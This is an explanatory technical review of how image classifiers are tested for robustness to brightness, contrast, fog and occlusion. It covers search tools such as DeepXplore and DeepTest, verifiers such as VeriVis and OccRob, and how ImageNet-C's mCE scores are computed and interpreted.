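A tester can use black squares to check directly for excessive invariance, because they can change the correct label in a known way. For example, the tester can cover part of an 8, ask people what digit they now see, and check whether the network's answer changes too. If the square hides the whole object, no class may be correct, but the network's confidence in the old label should still fall. If it stays high, the network is probably relying on the background.

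Training on images that are too heavily corrupted can encourage a detector to report objects it has almost no evidence for. In the drone study by Levy Birkental and colleagues, the training labels still marked drones that the heaviest fog had almost erased, so training rewarded the detector for reporting them. Running the detector on equally foggy frames without drones would show whether it had learned to report drones on so little evidence.

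## Searching for failures and proving their absence

After deciding how strong a corruption may be, a tester looks for settings within that range that make the network fail. Testing only a short list of severities can easily miss them. A search program does better because it uses the network's responses to choose which setting to try next. For some corruptions, a program can try every setting or prove that none changes the network's answer.

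### Making networks disagree

In DeepXplore, Pei and colleagues start from a seed image x that three networks all put in the same class c. The program picks one network j at random and changes x so as to raise

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x).

Fₖ(x)[c] is network k's confidence in class c. The total rises as network j's confidence in the class falls and the other networks' confidence rises. The last term, fₙ(x), is the output of a neuron n that no test has activated, so raising it also raises neuron coverage. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of each aim.

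The program repeats these steps:

1. It computes the gradient G, the rate at which the total would change as each pixel value rises.
2. It replaces G with an array that obeys the rule for the corruption under test.
3. It adds this array, multiplied by a step size, to the picture.
4. It runs all the networks on the result. If they disagree, it saves the picture and moves on to another seed. Otherwise it picks another inactive neuron and starts again from step 1.

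The lighting rule restricts step 2 to raising or lowering every pixel value by the same amount. Adding a small δ to each of N values changes the total by about δ · N · mean(G), so the program brightens the picture if the mean is positive and darkens it if the mean is negative. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, but under this rule the search runs along a single line from black to white. Pei and colleagues' two occlusion rules, for a blocked camera and a dirty lens, fit into the same step.

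The DeepXplore paper requires pixel values to stay between 0 and 255 and states no other limit on the shift. The published main loop runs until the networks disagree. With clipping and the step size of 10 that Pei and colleagues used for their image networks, 26 steps in one direction would turn any photograph completely white or black. If two networks then labelled the blank picture "sheet" and "fridge", that would still count as a difference, even though neither label is right or wrong. Riccio and Tonella found almost blank pictures among DeepXplore's results, which is consistent with this. A cap on the total shift would be easy to add, since the lighting rule has only one number to limit.

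### What the counts from 2,000 seeds mean

For each network, Pei and colleagues drew 2,000 random seeds from the test images and counted the differences the program found:

| Images | Networks | Differences found |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | LeNet-1, LeNet-4, LeNet-5 | 1,073, 1,968 and 827 |
| ImageNet | VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-50 | 1,969, 1,976 and 1,996 |
| Driving | Three variants of DAVE-2 | 1,720, 1,866 and 1,930 |

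All of these counts come from the lighting rule. The paper shows occlusion only in example pictures and gives no rate for it.

The ImageNet counts are suspiciously high. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) gives error rates of 29.5% for VGG-16 and 24.2% for ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs. If those rates apply here, the two networks must disagree on at least 5.3% of photographs before any change in lighting, or about 106 in 2,000. Seeds must be photographs on which all the networks initially agree, so at most about 1,894 should be usable. Perhaps the researchers drew their seeds only from such photographs, or perhaps some seeds produced more than one difference. The researchers may also have counted photographs on which the networks disagreed from the start, in which case lighting didn't cause some of the differences.

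Even if the figure of 1,996 out of 2,000 is accurate, it is weak evidence about ordinary daylight. The count gives a shift of 10 levels the same weight as a shift of 200, and a disagreement between two breeds of terrier the same weight as one between a dog and a lorry. Recording the smallest shift that causes each disagreement would be more useful and would add almost no computation to the search.

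A search that finds no disagreements is also hard to interpret, because the networks may just be near copies of each other. Pei and colleagues trained pairs of LeNet-1 networks on nearly the same digits. When the training sets differed by 10,000 images, the search needed 257 steps on average to find a disagreement. When they differed by 100 images, it needed 616, and when they differed by one image, it found none in 1,000 steps.

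### A greedy search over pairs of changes

DeepTest works on one driving network at a time and compares its steering angle with a human-labelled one, so it needs no second network. Tian and colleagues used the search to find combinations of changes that activate new neurons:

1. The program takes a picture from a stack, which at first holds only the seeds.
2. It picks two changes, such as brightness and rotation, with a random setting for each. If some changes have already worked on this picture, it takes one of those first.
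3. It applies both changes and runs the network.
4. If the new picture activates neurons that no earlier test had activated, the program saves it, remembers both changes, and puts the new picture on the stack. If not, it counts a failed try.
5. After a fixed number of failed tries it moves on to the next picture.

The search is greedy because it keeps any pair that immediately raises coverage, without considering later steps. New pictures go back on the stack, so the program may alter them again. Each brightness or contrast change stays within the ranges given earlier, but the published procedure doesn't limit how many changes can accumulate. A single step can also rotate the picture by up to 30 degrees or shift it by up to 100 pixels in each direction.

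The search is good at raising coverage. In the part of Chauffeur that processes single images, 100 seed images activated 46% of the neurons. Tian and colleagues applied each of seven simple changes at ten settings to those seeds, producing 7,000 pictures that raised coverage to 75%. The greedy search reached 88% with only 254 pictures. In another network, Epoch, the corresponding figures were 25%, 41% and 51%. However, the 7,000 pictures each had one change and the 254 had at least two, so combining changes may have raised coverage more than the greedy choice of changes did. A run with random pairs of changes would have shown which mattered more.

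### What 6,339 errors add up to

Tian and colleagues count an altered picture as an error if its squared steering error exceeds λ times the network's original mean squared error, and they report their main results at λ = 5:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | 0 | 43 |
| Other simple changes | 24 | 85 | 34 | 143 |
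| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 | 4,448 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 | 741 |
| Greedy search | 89 | 65 | 666 | 820 |
| All | 1,092 | 393 | 4,854 | 6,339 |

The paper's running text gives the fog and rain totals the wrong way round, but its tables agree with each other.

Nearly two thirds of all the errors come from one network, Rambo, in fog, and they may well have a single cause. Rambo receives the differences between three consecutive video frames instead of the frames themselves, and fog shrinks those differences along with the rest of the contrast. Fixing this one weakness might remove 4,000 errors from the table.

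The totals also can't be used to rank the networks, because the rule allows larger deviations for a less accurate network. The mean squared errors on the original pictures were 0.05 for Rambo, 0.06 for Chauffeur and 0.10 for Epoch. At λ = 5, the rule allows Rambo to be off by about 12.5 degrees, Chauffeur by 13.7 degrees and Epoch by 17.7 degrees. Epoch has the fewest errors in the table, even though it was the least accurate of the three.

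For the simple changes, Tian and colleagues counted errors only at settings where the network's mean squared error stayed within ε = 0.03 of its value on the original pictures. This filter makes sense for rotation, because a picture turned by 30 degrees may need a different steering angle, so a large average error may come from outdated labels. But they also applied it to brightness, which doesn't move the road, and there it excludes the worst failures. Rambo's mean squared error can rise only to about 0.08 before the filter removes a setting. Each counted error is above 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, so at most 0.08/0.25, or 32%, of the pictures can fail at any setting that passes the filter. If Rambo had failed on half of the pictures at some brightness level, the table would show no errors from that level. They did not filter the results for fog, rain and the greedy search, which makes those counts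 even harder to compare with the 144 for brightness.

The counts depend as much on the choice of λ as on the networks' behavior. When λ rises from 1 to 10, the fog count falls from 9,018 to 2,801, and the combined count for all the simple changes falls from 23,391 to 3.

Tian and colleagues checked the reported errors themselves and judged 130 to be false positives, cases where the steering was safe. False positives made up 2% of the reported errors overall, but 8% for the simple changes and 6% for the greedy search. They call this check subjective and approximate. Outside reviewers who didn't know which pictures the program had flagged would have made the check more convincing.

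The altered pictures helped to repair a network. Tian and colleagues added fog and rain to one recorded drive and retrained Epoch on its original data plus a random 66% of the altered frames. On the remaining 34%, the mean squared error fell from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. On the unaltered versions it fell from 0.10 to 0.09. But neighbouring frames of a video are nearly identical, so a random split leaves close copies of the test frames in the training set. Testing on frames from a different drive would have been harder and fairer.

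### Does activating more neurons find more faults?

DeepXplore and DeepTest are both designed partly to raise neuron coverage. The idea comes from ordinary software testing, where a line of code that no test runs may hide a bug. Counting lines of code doesn't work for a network, because nearly every input runs all of them. Pei and colleagues found that ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for every network but activated at most about a third of the neurons. They hoped that an inactive neuron, like an unused line of code, might hold a rule that no test had checked.

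Some evidence suggests that neurons track what a picture shows. In LeNet-5, two digits of the same class shared 74 active neurons on average, while two digits of different classes shared only 46. Tian and colleagues measured the correlation between neuron coverage and steering angle, which was 0.78 for Epoch but only about −0.1 for Chauffeur and Rambo. Neither result shows that higher coverage helps a tester find more faults.

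The most direct test in DeepXplore gave the opposite result. Pei and colleagues ran the search three times on 2,000 MNIST digits with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and on (λ₂ = 1). Switching it on raised coverage by just over one percentage point and reduced the number of differences by 10 to 14%. They argue that the number of differences is a poor measure, because tiny variations on one picture can produce any number of them from the same root cause. That is a fair point, and Rambo's 4,112 fog errors are a good example.

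They argue instead that coverage makes the failures more diverse. They measure diversity as the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values, averaged over the failing pictures, and it rose by 7% to 30%. These runs used the lighting rule, which shifts every pixel equally, so apart from clipping, the sum is the size of the shift times the number of pixels. The increase shows that the coverage term pushed the pictures further towards black or white, but it isn't evidence that the failures had more causes. Bigger shifts are also more likely to make the digit unreadable.

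Ben Braiek and Khomh (2019), in *DeepEvolution*, argue for coverage using a different kind of search. They combined brightness, contrast and other changes, and used seven optimisation methods to look for combinations that activate new neurons. Starting from 50 MNIST digits, each method raised coverage from 45% to between 87% and 95% and found between 378 and 1,702 misclassified pictures. Ben Braiek and Khomh take this as a sign that higher coverage exposes more errors. Among six of the methods, higher coverage mostly went with more errors, but the seventh had the highest coverage and found only 488, while another with almost the same coverage found 1,702. More importantly, the comparison had no search that ignored coverage, so it can't show whether coverage helped or whether any large batch of altered digits would have exposed as many errors.

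Harel-Canada and colleagues (2020) tested the assumption directly in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They added a term that promotes coverage to existing attack methods and examined the resulting test pictures. Higher coverage was associated with fewer detected defects, less natural pictures, and wrong answers more concentrated in a few classes. They used pixel perturbations, so the result may not carry over to fog or brightness, but it agrees with the drop in differences that Pei and colleagues saw when they promoted coverage.

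Coverage also reaches its maximum quickly. DeepXplore activated every neuron outside the fully connected layers of the three ImageNet networks with 35 seeds, in about 45 seconds. Beyond that point, a test set of 35,000 seeds gets the same score as one of 35. A higher activation threshold would delay the problem, but there is no principled way to choose one.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), who also worked with pixel perturbations, cite several other studies in *RobOT* that found little connection between coverage and how well a network withstands altered inputs. They suggest using the loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce, which is large when the network gives low confidence to the correct label. Fixing a bug found by a test improves ordinary software, but a network has to be retrained, so a test is useful only if retraining on it helps. Wang and colleagues therefore prefer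 tests with a high loss, especially pictures where the loss has levelled off and further small changes can barely raise it. They report that retraining on such tests improved robustness 50.65% more than retraining on tests chosen by DeepGini, an earlier selection method.

On current evidence, a tester looking for failures under brightness or contrast changes has little reason to aim for coverage. The loss is a more sensible guide because it measures how close the network is to a mistake, though a tester with only one setting to vary may not need a guide.

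### Trying every setting

VeriVis takes one photograph, produces every distinct picture that a corruption can make from it, and runs the network on each. Settings that give the same picture after rounding need only one test. Pei and colleagues call the remaining settings "critical parameter values".

For brightness, the settings to try are the whole numbers. A contrast change multiplies each pixel value by a gain, and the picture changes only when the gain becomes large enough to move some pixel to the next whole number. The gain that takes an old value n to a new value m is m/n, and both values lie between 0 and 255, so there are at most 256 × 256 = 65,536 gains to try, however large the picture. A black square of fixed size has one setting for each position.

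Pei and colleagues tested 12 kinds of change on 15 systems, including six ImageNet classifiers, four driving networks and five commercial services. These are their figures for VGG-19. The counts imply that the square was 41 pixels wide:

| Change | Range | Pictures per photograph | Time | Settings that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | −100 to 100 | 200 | 5 seconds | 42 (21%) |
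| Contrast | Gain of 0.5 to 2 | Up to 32,512 | 225 seconds | 3,496 (11%) |
| Black square | Every position | 33,856 | 238 seconds | 1,657 (5%) |

The last column averages over only ten photographs. A setting counts if the network's top answer differs from its answer for the unaltered photograph, whether or not either answer was right.

The driving networks varied more. Rambo's steering changed by more than the permitted amount at about 0.2% of the square's positions, while a copy of Nvidia's original DAVE-2 design failed at 40%. But Rambo was more sensitive to brightness, failing at 90 of the 200 settings compared with 36 for the DAVE-2 copy.

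The failing settings are scattered across the range rather than grouped at one end. Pei and colleagues found no obvious pattern among the brightness values that changed the MobileNet classifier's answer. A search that follows the gradient handles scattered failures badly, because each run moves towards one nearby failure and misses the rest. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many brightness failures as a gradient search like DeepXplore's. The comparison somewhat favours VeriVis, though, because a gradient search usually aims to find only one failure for each photograph.

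When VeriVis finds no failure, it has proved that none exists for that photograph and that range of settings. Pei and colleagues write that on average they could verify about 31.7% of images in this way. This figure matches the average of four tests of MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet photographs. The tests covered median smoothing (a kind of blur), erosion, dilation and mirror images, but not brightness, contrast or occlusion, so the paper gives no comparable figure for those changes. MobileNet classifies 70.7% of the same photographs correctly, so it must often have given the right answer for a photograph and a different one for a slightly altered copy.

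The method uses only the network's inputs and outputs, so it works on systems that a tester can reach only over the internet. Brightness changes altered the top answer of each of the five commercial services at between 25 and 101 of the 200 settings. Some of these changes may be harmless, because such services return general tags and a switch from "dog" to "animal" would count as a failure.

VeriVis can also handle a simple fog test. Pei and colleagues blurred one fog pattern by different amounts, laid it over the photographs and found hundreds of failures across three systems. A pass would cover only that pattern, and no program could try all the random fog patterns that ImageNet-C can generate.

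The other obstacle is the number of combinations. Changing brightness and contrast together produces up to 200 × 32,512, or about 6.5 million, versions of one photograph. VGG-19 takes 5.9 milliseconds per version, so checking them all would take almost 11 hours.

### Writing a brightness change into the network

A verifier takes a network and a range of inputs and computes limits on the output, so it can cover a whole range of settings without testing each one. Most verifiers are designed for pixel perturbations. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra et al., 2020) shows how to use them for brightness and contrast. Its method, Semantify-NN, adds a layer that takes the brightness setting as input and passes the altered picture to the network.

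A very small example shows why this helps. Take a picture with two pixels, 0.6 and 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a network that computes

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂),
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.7),
score = 2h₁ − h₂.

ReLU(z) equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and many networks apply it in every neuron. Suppose a score above 0 means the network chooses the correct label. The unaltered picture gives h₁ = 0.4, h₂ = 0.1 and a score of 0.7.

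Now let the brightness change by any δ from −0.2 to 0.2. The extra layer computes x₁ = 0.6 + δ and x₂ = 0.2 + δ. The difference between the pixels stays at 0.4, so h₁ is always 0.4. The second neuron becomes ReLU(0.1 + 2δ), which lies between 0 and 0.5. The score is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 for every δ in the range, whether or not it corresponds to a whole-number level, so the label is safe. The calculation also gives the first setting that fails, δ = 0.35, where h₂ reaches 0.8 and the score drops to 0.

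Without the extra layer, the tester would have to let each pixel vary independently by up to 0.2. That range includes the picture (0.4, 0.4), which has a score of −0.1. The verifier would correctly report a failure, but no change in brightness can make the two pixels equal. The extra layer excludes such pictures by making every pixel depend on the same number.

In a larger network the limits get looser with each layer, because a fast verifier treats the neurons as if they could all take their worst values at once. The tester can tighten the limits by cutting the brightness range into, say, 20 pieces and checking each one, which takes 20 calculations. But when each of 150,528 pixel values has its own range, even halving every range produces far too many combinations to check.

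The same approach covers other rules from earlier sections. The ImageNet-C contrast change is m + c(x − m), and for a given photograph only c varies, so one extra layer can compute it. Clipping at 0 and 1 needs two more ReLU steps:

clip(y) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(y)).

Even the ImageNet-C fog fits if the cloud P stays fixed. With u = c/(M + c), the rule becomes

x' = (1 − u)·x + u·M·P,

which changes in a straight line as u grows. A verifier could then cover every fog strength at once for that cloud, although the proof would not extend to the next random cloud. Fog that thickens with distance is harder, because the transmission falls exponentially with β and does so at a different rate for each pixel.

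### Proving that a small square doesn't matter

A black square is more awkward to write as a layer, because moving it switches some pixels off and others on. Guo and colleagues solved this in OccRob with four extra layers that use only weighted sums and ReLU. For a square that starts at row a and is h rows high, the network first works out how much of each row i it covers:

rᵢ = ReLU(1 − ReLU(a − i) − ReLU(i + 1 − a − h)).

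This is 1 for a covered row, 0 for an uncovered one and a fraction for a row that the square partly overlaps. The same formula gives cⱼ for each column j. The pixel in row i and column j is covered to the extent

sᵢⱼ = ReLU(rᵢ + cⱼ − 1),

and its new value is x + sᵢⱼ(v − x), where v is the colour of the square.

One example is a picture of four pixels, with values 0.4 and 0.6 in the top row and 0.55 and 0.72 in the bottom row. A black square one pixel wide at row 1, column 2 changes the 0.6 to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. At row 1.5, the square covers half of each right-hand pixel, reducing their values to 0.3 and 0.36. The verifier receives the combined network and a range of positions, and either proves that the label never changes or returns a position where it does.

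Guo and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method can solve every case in a reasonable time as networks grow. They tested small, fully connected networks with 70 to 1,300 ReLU neurons that classified MNIST digits or German traffic signs. On a 32-core workstation, OccRob took 6 to 51 seconds per picture for the smallest networks and up to 288 seconds for the largest. A solver given a more direct encoding of the problem took up to 989 seconds for the medium networks and never finished on the large ones.

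Another test used patches whose pixels don't have to be black. Each pixel in the patch could change independently, up to a limit. With a patch of 2 by 2 pixels and a limit of 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, a digit network with 600 ReLU neurons was provably safe on 28 of 30 digits. With 5 by 5 pixels and a limit of 0.4, it was provably safe on 8. At the milder setting, a proof took about 120 seconds on average and a counterexample about 12. Proofs take longer because the verifier has to rule out every position, whereas it can stop searching at the first failure.

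OccRob is unnecessary for a plain black square at whole-pixel positions, because a program can test every position directly. A square 5 pixels wide fits into a 28-by-28 digit image in 576 places, and a small network can classify 576 images in well under a second. OccRob is worth using when the square may sit between pixels or when its colours may vary. If each of the 25 pixels in the square can take 25 different grey levels, there are about 10³⁵ patterns for every position, which is too many for any computer to try.

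Other verifiers handle much larger networks than OccRob did. α,β-CROWN, which won the yearly verification competition VNN-COMP each time from 2021 to 2024, works on convolutional networks with millions of weights, mostly against small pixel perturbations. Its success depends heavily on how the developer trained the network and how wide a range the tester chooses. For brightness alone, testers can already use VeriVis, which gives a definite answer for VGG-19 in five seconds per photograph and doesn't slow down much for a bigger network. A verifier is more useful for brightness and contrast together, because the tester would otherwise have to check 6.5 million pictures, while the verifier has only two numbers to vary.

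## How ImageNet-C turns corruptions into a score

Search programs and verifiers look for failures one photograph at a time. To compare whole networks, researchers mostly use ImageNet-C, which tests every network on the same fixed set of corrupted photographs and averages each network's errors into one number, the mean corruption error (mCE).

### What the benchmark contains

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. That makes 75 corrupted copies of the set, or 3.75 million images.

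| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression |

ImageNet-C groups brightness with the weather corruptions and contrast with the digital ones, but the grouping doesn't affect the score because mCE averages over the 15 corruptions, not the four groups. Fog, brightness and contrast together make up a fifth of the average, while the noise and blur corruptions make up nearly half.

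ImageNet-C has no black-square corruption. Snow and frost hide parts of a picture, but not as one solid block. The closest corruption is spatter, which imitates rain or mud on a lens, one of four extra corruptions that don't count towards the score. A good mCE is therefore no evidence that a network can handle a black square.

Hendrycks and Dietterich also made smaller editions, including CIFAR-10-C, which uses the 32-pixel pictures of CIFAR-10. It takes little compute to run and is still in use. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) includes it among 18 image classification benchmarks for models with up to seven billion parameters. The researchers fitted a simple classifier to each model's output on clean CIFAR-10 pictures, then tested it on the corrupted ones.

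### The rule against training on the test

The first version of the paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. The 2019 version keeps the rule but adds that researchers should state whether they broke it. Researchers can train with other distortions, such as uniform noise, and with cropping and mirroring. They can use the four extra corruptions to tune a method.

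The rule exists because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network copes with changes it hasn't seen in training. People cope with such changes easily, and Hendrycks and Dietterich give the example of a new Instagram filter. A network trained on the test's fog effect only has to recognise the same effect again. Mu and Gilmer's digit network did almost perfectly in fog after such training, but that doesn't show it would handle any other kind of haze.

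The rule against training on the test corruptions is harder to apply to models that learn from pictures collected online. *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020) includes a network first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, many of which had probably been through the app's brightness and contrast filters. This didn't break the rule, but it is no longer safe to assume that those two corruptions were new to the network.

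### From error rates to mCE

For each corruption, the tester measures the share of pictures that the network gets wrong at each severity, E₁ to E₅. AlexNet's error rates on the same pictures are A₁ to A₅. The corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

usually multiplied by 100. The mCE is the average of the 15 corruption errors. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition.

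ImageNet-C divides a model's error by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. Averaged over the five severities, AlexNet misclassifies 56.5% of brightened pictures, 81.9% of foggy ones and 85.3% of those with reduced contrast. A model with 30% error on brightness and 45% on contrast therefore scores about 53% on both (30/56.5 and 45/85.3), which means it does equally well on the two relative to AlexNet.

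*Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) explains that the division gives all corruptions roughly similar weight in the total. It also makes a percentage point of error on an easy corruption count for more. One point of brightness error adds 1.77 to that corruption error, and one point of contrast error adds only 1.17. This can change which of two models comes out ahead:

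| | Brightness error | Contrast error | Plain average | Average of the two CEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30% | 45% | 37.5% | 52.9 |
| Model B | 33% | 41% | 37.0% | 53.2 |

Model A has the better score even though model B makes fewer mistakes in total. Neither ranking is wrong, but the AlexNet weighting only makes sense if AlexNet's error rate on each corruption is a good guide to how much that corruption matters, and there is no particular reason why it should be. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) reports the plain average alongside mCE, so readers can see whether the weighting made a difference.

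Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used, and some researchers have chosen one other than AlexNet. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2025) divides by the errors of CLIP ViT-L/14, a model trained to match pictures with captions. An mCE of 100 in that paper means as many errors as CLIP, a far higher standard than matching AlexNet. Papers that use AlexNet have not all used the same error figures for it, according to *CEB Improves Model Robustness*.

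### Relative mCE

A network's mCE mixes two things, how often it is wrong on ordinary photographs and how much worse it gets when they are corrupted. Relative mCE keeps only the second. With E₀ and A₀ for the two networks' errors on clean images, the formula for one corruption is

relative CE = [(E₁ − E₀) + … + (E₅ − E₀)] / [(A₁ − A₀) + … + (A₅ − A₀)].

The formula printed in Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 paper is unclear about whether the clean error is subtracted once or at every severity. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) subtracts it at every severity, which fits the values that Hendrycks and Dietterich published.

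Suppose one model's error rises from 40% on clear pictures to an average of 60% in fog, and another's rises from 20% to 50%. AlexNet's rises by 38.4 points, from 43.5% to 81.9%.

| | Clear | Fog | CE | Relative CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 73 | 52 |
| Second model | 20% | 50% | 61 | 78 |

The first model loses less accuracy in fog, so it has the better relative CE. The second is still the better choice for classifying foggy pictures, because it makes fewer mistakes both in fog and in clear air. A network that gives the same answer to every picture would have a perfect relative mCE of 0. The measure is useful for checking whether a design has become more robust, but not for choosing a network.

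### The 2019 findings

Hendrycks and Dietterich compared networks from AlexNet (2012) to ResNet-50 (2015), all trained on clean images. The last three columns give the relative CE for brightness, contrast and fog.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Relative mCE | Brightness | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 122.9 | 82 | 88 | 98 |
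| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7 | 103.9 | 67 | 89 | 87 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 105.0 | 62 | 79 | 89 |

Newer designs had a lower mCE, but relative mCE ended slightly higher than it started. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement and that robustness itself had "barely changed". Among the ResNets, ResNet-50 is clearly better on mCE but very slightly worse on relative mCE.

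The conclusion holds for the average over 15 corruptions, but not for brightness, fog or contrast, on which ResNet-50 lost less accuracy than AlexNet. Brightness raised ResNet-50's error by about 8 points and AlexNet's by 13, fog by 30 and 38, and reduced contrast by 37 and 42. Other corruptions kept the average relative score high, especially elastic stretching (146), JPEG compression (132) and frosted glass blur (126). Stretching and compression raised AlexNet's error by only about 21 and 17 points, so a few extra points of error on either raise the relative score a lot.

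The flat trend also didn't hold for every network in the paper. ResNeXt-101, a larger network related to ResNet-50, had an mCE of 62.2 and a relative mCE of 80.1.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Overall scores have improved greatly since then. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a vision transformer with seven billion parameters that learned from images without labels. To compare it with other large models, the researchers left each model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, using clean ImageNet photographs. Lower ImageNet-C scores are better. The figures are presumably mCE, in which case the last column shows what each model would score if corruption caused no extra errors, which is its clean error times 1.29.

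| Model | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C score | Score with no loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 19.6 | 15.0 |
| PEcore | 89.3% | 22.7 | 13.8 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 24.1 | 16.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 30.0 | 14.1 |

DINOv3 is less than 5 points above its floor, which means that an average corruption lowers its accuracy by only 3 or 4 percentage points. There isn't much left to gain, but ImageNet-C scores can still differ considerably between strong models. PEcore and SigLIP 2 are almost equally accurate on clean photographs, yet their scores are more than 7 points apart.

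These totals could hide a weakness in fog or low contrast. Results for single corruptions come mostly from papers on adapting models to corrupted images, such as *NEO* (2025) and *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026). Here is the accuracy of their models before any adaptation:

| Model | Paper | Fog | Brightness | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Small | *NEO* | 46.3% | 70.4% | |
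| ViT-Large | *NEO* | 62.6% | 80.2% | |
| CLIP | *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation* | 37.0% | 55.0% | 17.6% |

Papers of this type often use only the strongest severity, so the CLIP row shouldn't be compared with the other two rows, and none of the three should be compared with the DINOv3 totals.

Fog still separates models well. ViT-Large beats ViT-Small by 16 points in fog and by 10 under brightness, with margins of error of about half a point. The two gaps are similar in relative terms, because ViT-Large makes about a third fewer errors than ViT-Small on both tests. The main limit of the brightness test is that strong models make few errors on it. The contrast test leaves the most room for improvement, with CLIP at 17.6%, though at a contrast factor of 0.05 some of the remaining errors may be on pictures that nobody could label.

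*STAMP* (2026) describes a way to predict how well a model will do on unfamiliar images without testing it on them. The paper compares the predicted ranking of 27 models with their real ranking on each ImageNet-C corruption, where a correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical. The correlation was 0.929 for brightness, 0.838 for fog and 0.756 for contrast, the lowest of all 15 corruptions. So contrast seems to be the corruption where prediction is the weakest substitute for testing, at least with this predictor. *STAMP* attributes the low figure to contrast changes making models more confident without making the objects any easier to recognise. That may be right, but the correlation alone doesn't establish the cause.

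Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C also differs between models. *Technical note on: Zero-Training Feature-Space Alignment via Information Geometry* (2026) compares several methods on three networks. In severity 3 fog, accuracy was 68 to 73% with ResNet-50, 69 to 78% with a small DINOv3 and 84 to 86% with CLIP, excluding one method that did badly with two of the networks.

*SwordBench* (2026) drops severity 5 of ImageNet-C because the damage often hides the object. This is sensible if the labels no longer fit the images, but it makes the average look better, and the result isn't directly comparable with a score that covers all five severities.

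### Stored files and image size

Two teams can get different ImageNet-C scores for the same network, for example if one uses the official JPEG-compressed files and the other runs the corruption code and passes the images straight to the network. Schneider and colleagues used the official files, as Hendrycks and Dietterich advise, and cite earlier work that found lower accuracy on these files than on freshly corrupted images. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) treats the two as separate tests, with one result for fog images loaded from disk and another for fog added in memory.

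Image size is another reason. The standard files are already cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, which a transformer with 16-pixel patches divides into 196 patches. The DINOv3 comparison used inputs 448 or 512 pixels wide, which gives every transformer 1,024 patches. Enlarging a stored file increases the computation the network applies to the image, although it adds no detail. Some of the progress since 2020 may therefore come from larger inputs.

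Enlarging the picture before or after corrupting it can also affect the result. For contrast, the order makes almost no difference, because the same formula applies to every pixel and enlarging barely changes the mean. The order matters more for fog, since enlarging a foggy picture also enlarges the wisps. It matters most for blur, because a blur 10 pixels wide is half as wide relative to a picture twice as large. An mCE is hard to reproduce unless it is reported with the image size and the order of these steps.

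### Letting the network adjust to the test images

The biggest change to a score can come from a small adjustment to batch normalisation. The averages that these layers store from training are out of date once every picture is foggy. Schneider and colleagues updated them with averages from the corrupted test images:

μ = N/(N + n) · μ_train + n/(N + n) · μ_test.

Here n is the number of test images, and N sets how much the training average counts, as if it came from N images. The variance follows the same formula. A very large N gives the ordinary network, and N = 0 uses the test images alone. The method needs no labels and doesn't change the network's weights.

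| Test images used to adjust ResNet-50 | mCE |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7 |
| 1 | 71.4 |
| 8 | 65.0 |
| All 50,000 with the same corruption and severity | 62.2 |

The full adjustment improves the score by 14.5 points, more than half of the gap between AlexNet and ResNet-50. Much of the network's apparent inability to recognise corrupted objects therefore came from outdated averages. The images still contained useful detail that the network had already learned to use.

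This helps with contrast. Reducing the contrast multiplies the output of an edge-detecting filter by a factor c. If c is the same for every picture in the batch, the measured standard deviation is also multiplied by c, and dividing by it restores the original signal, apart from rounding. The correction is only partial for a filter that responds to overall brightness, because the contrast rule doesn't change each picture's mean, so the differences between bright and dark pictures don't shrink with everything else.

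The method depends on all the images having the same corruption. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities together, the method barely lowered ResNet-50's error, from 61.1% to 60.9%. They point out that shared corruption is common in practice, since a car in fog usually stays in fog for a while. But they also warn testers to shuffle the images so that each batch contains many classes, and a car can't shuffle its video. Frames from one street look alike, so the new averages would reflect the street as well as the fog.

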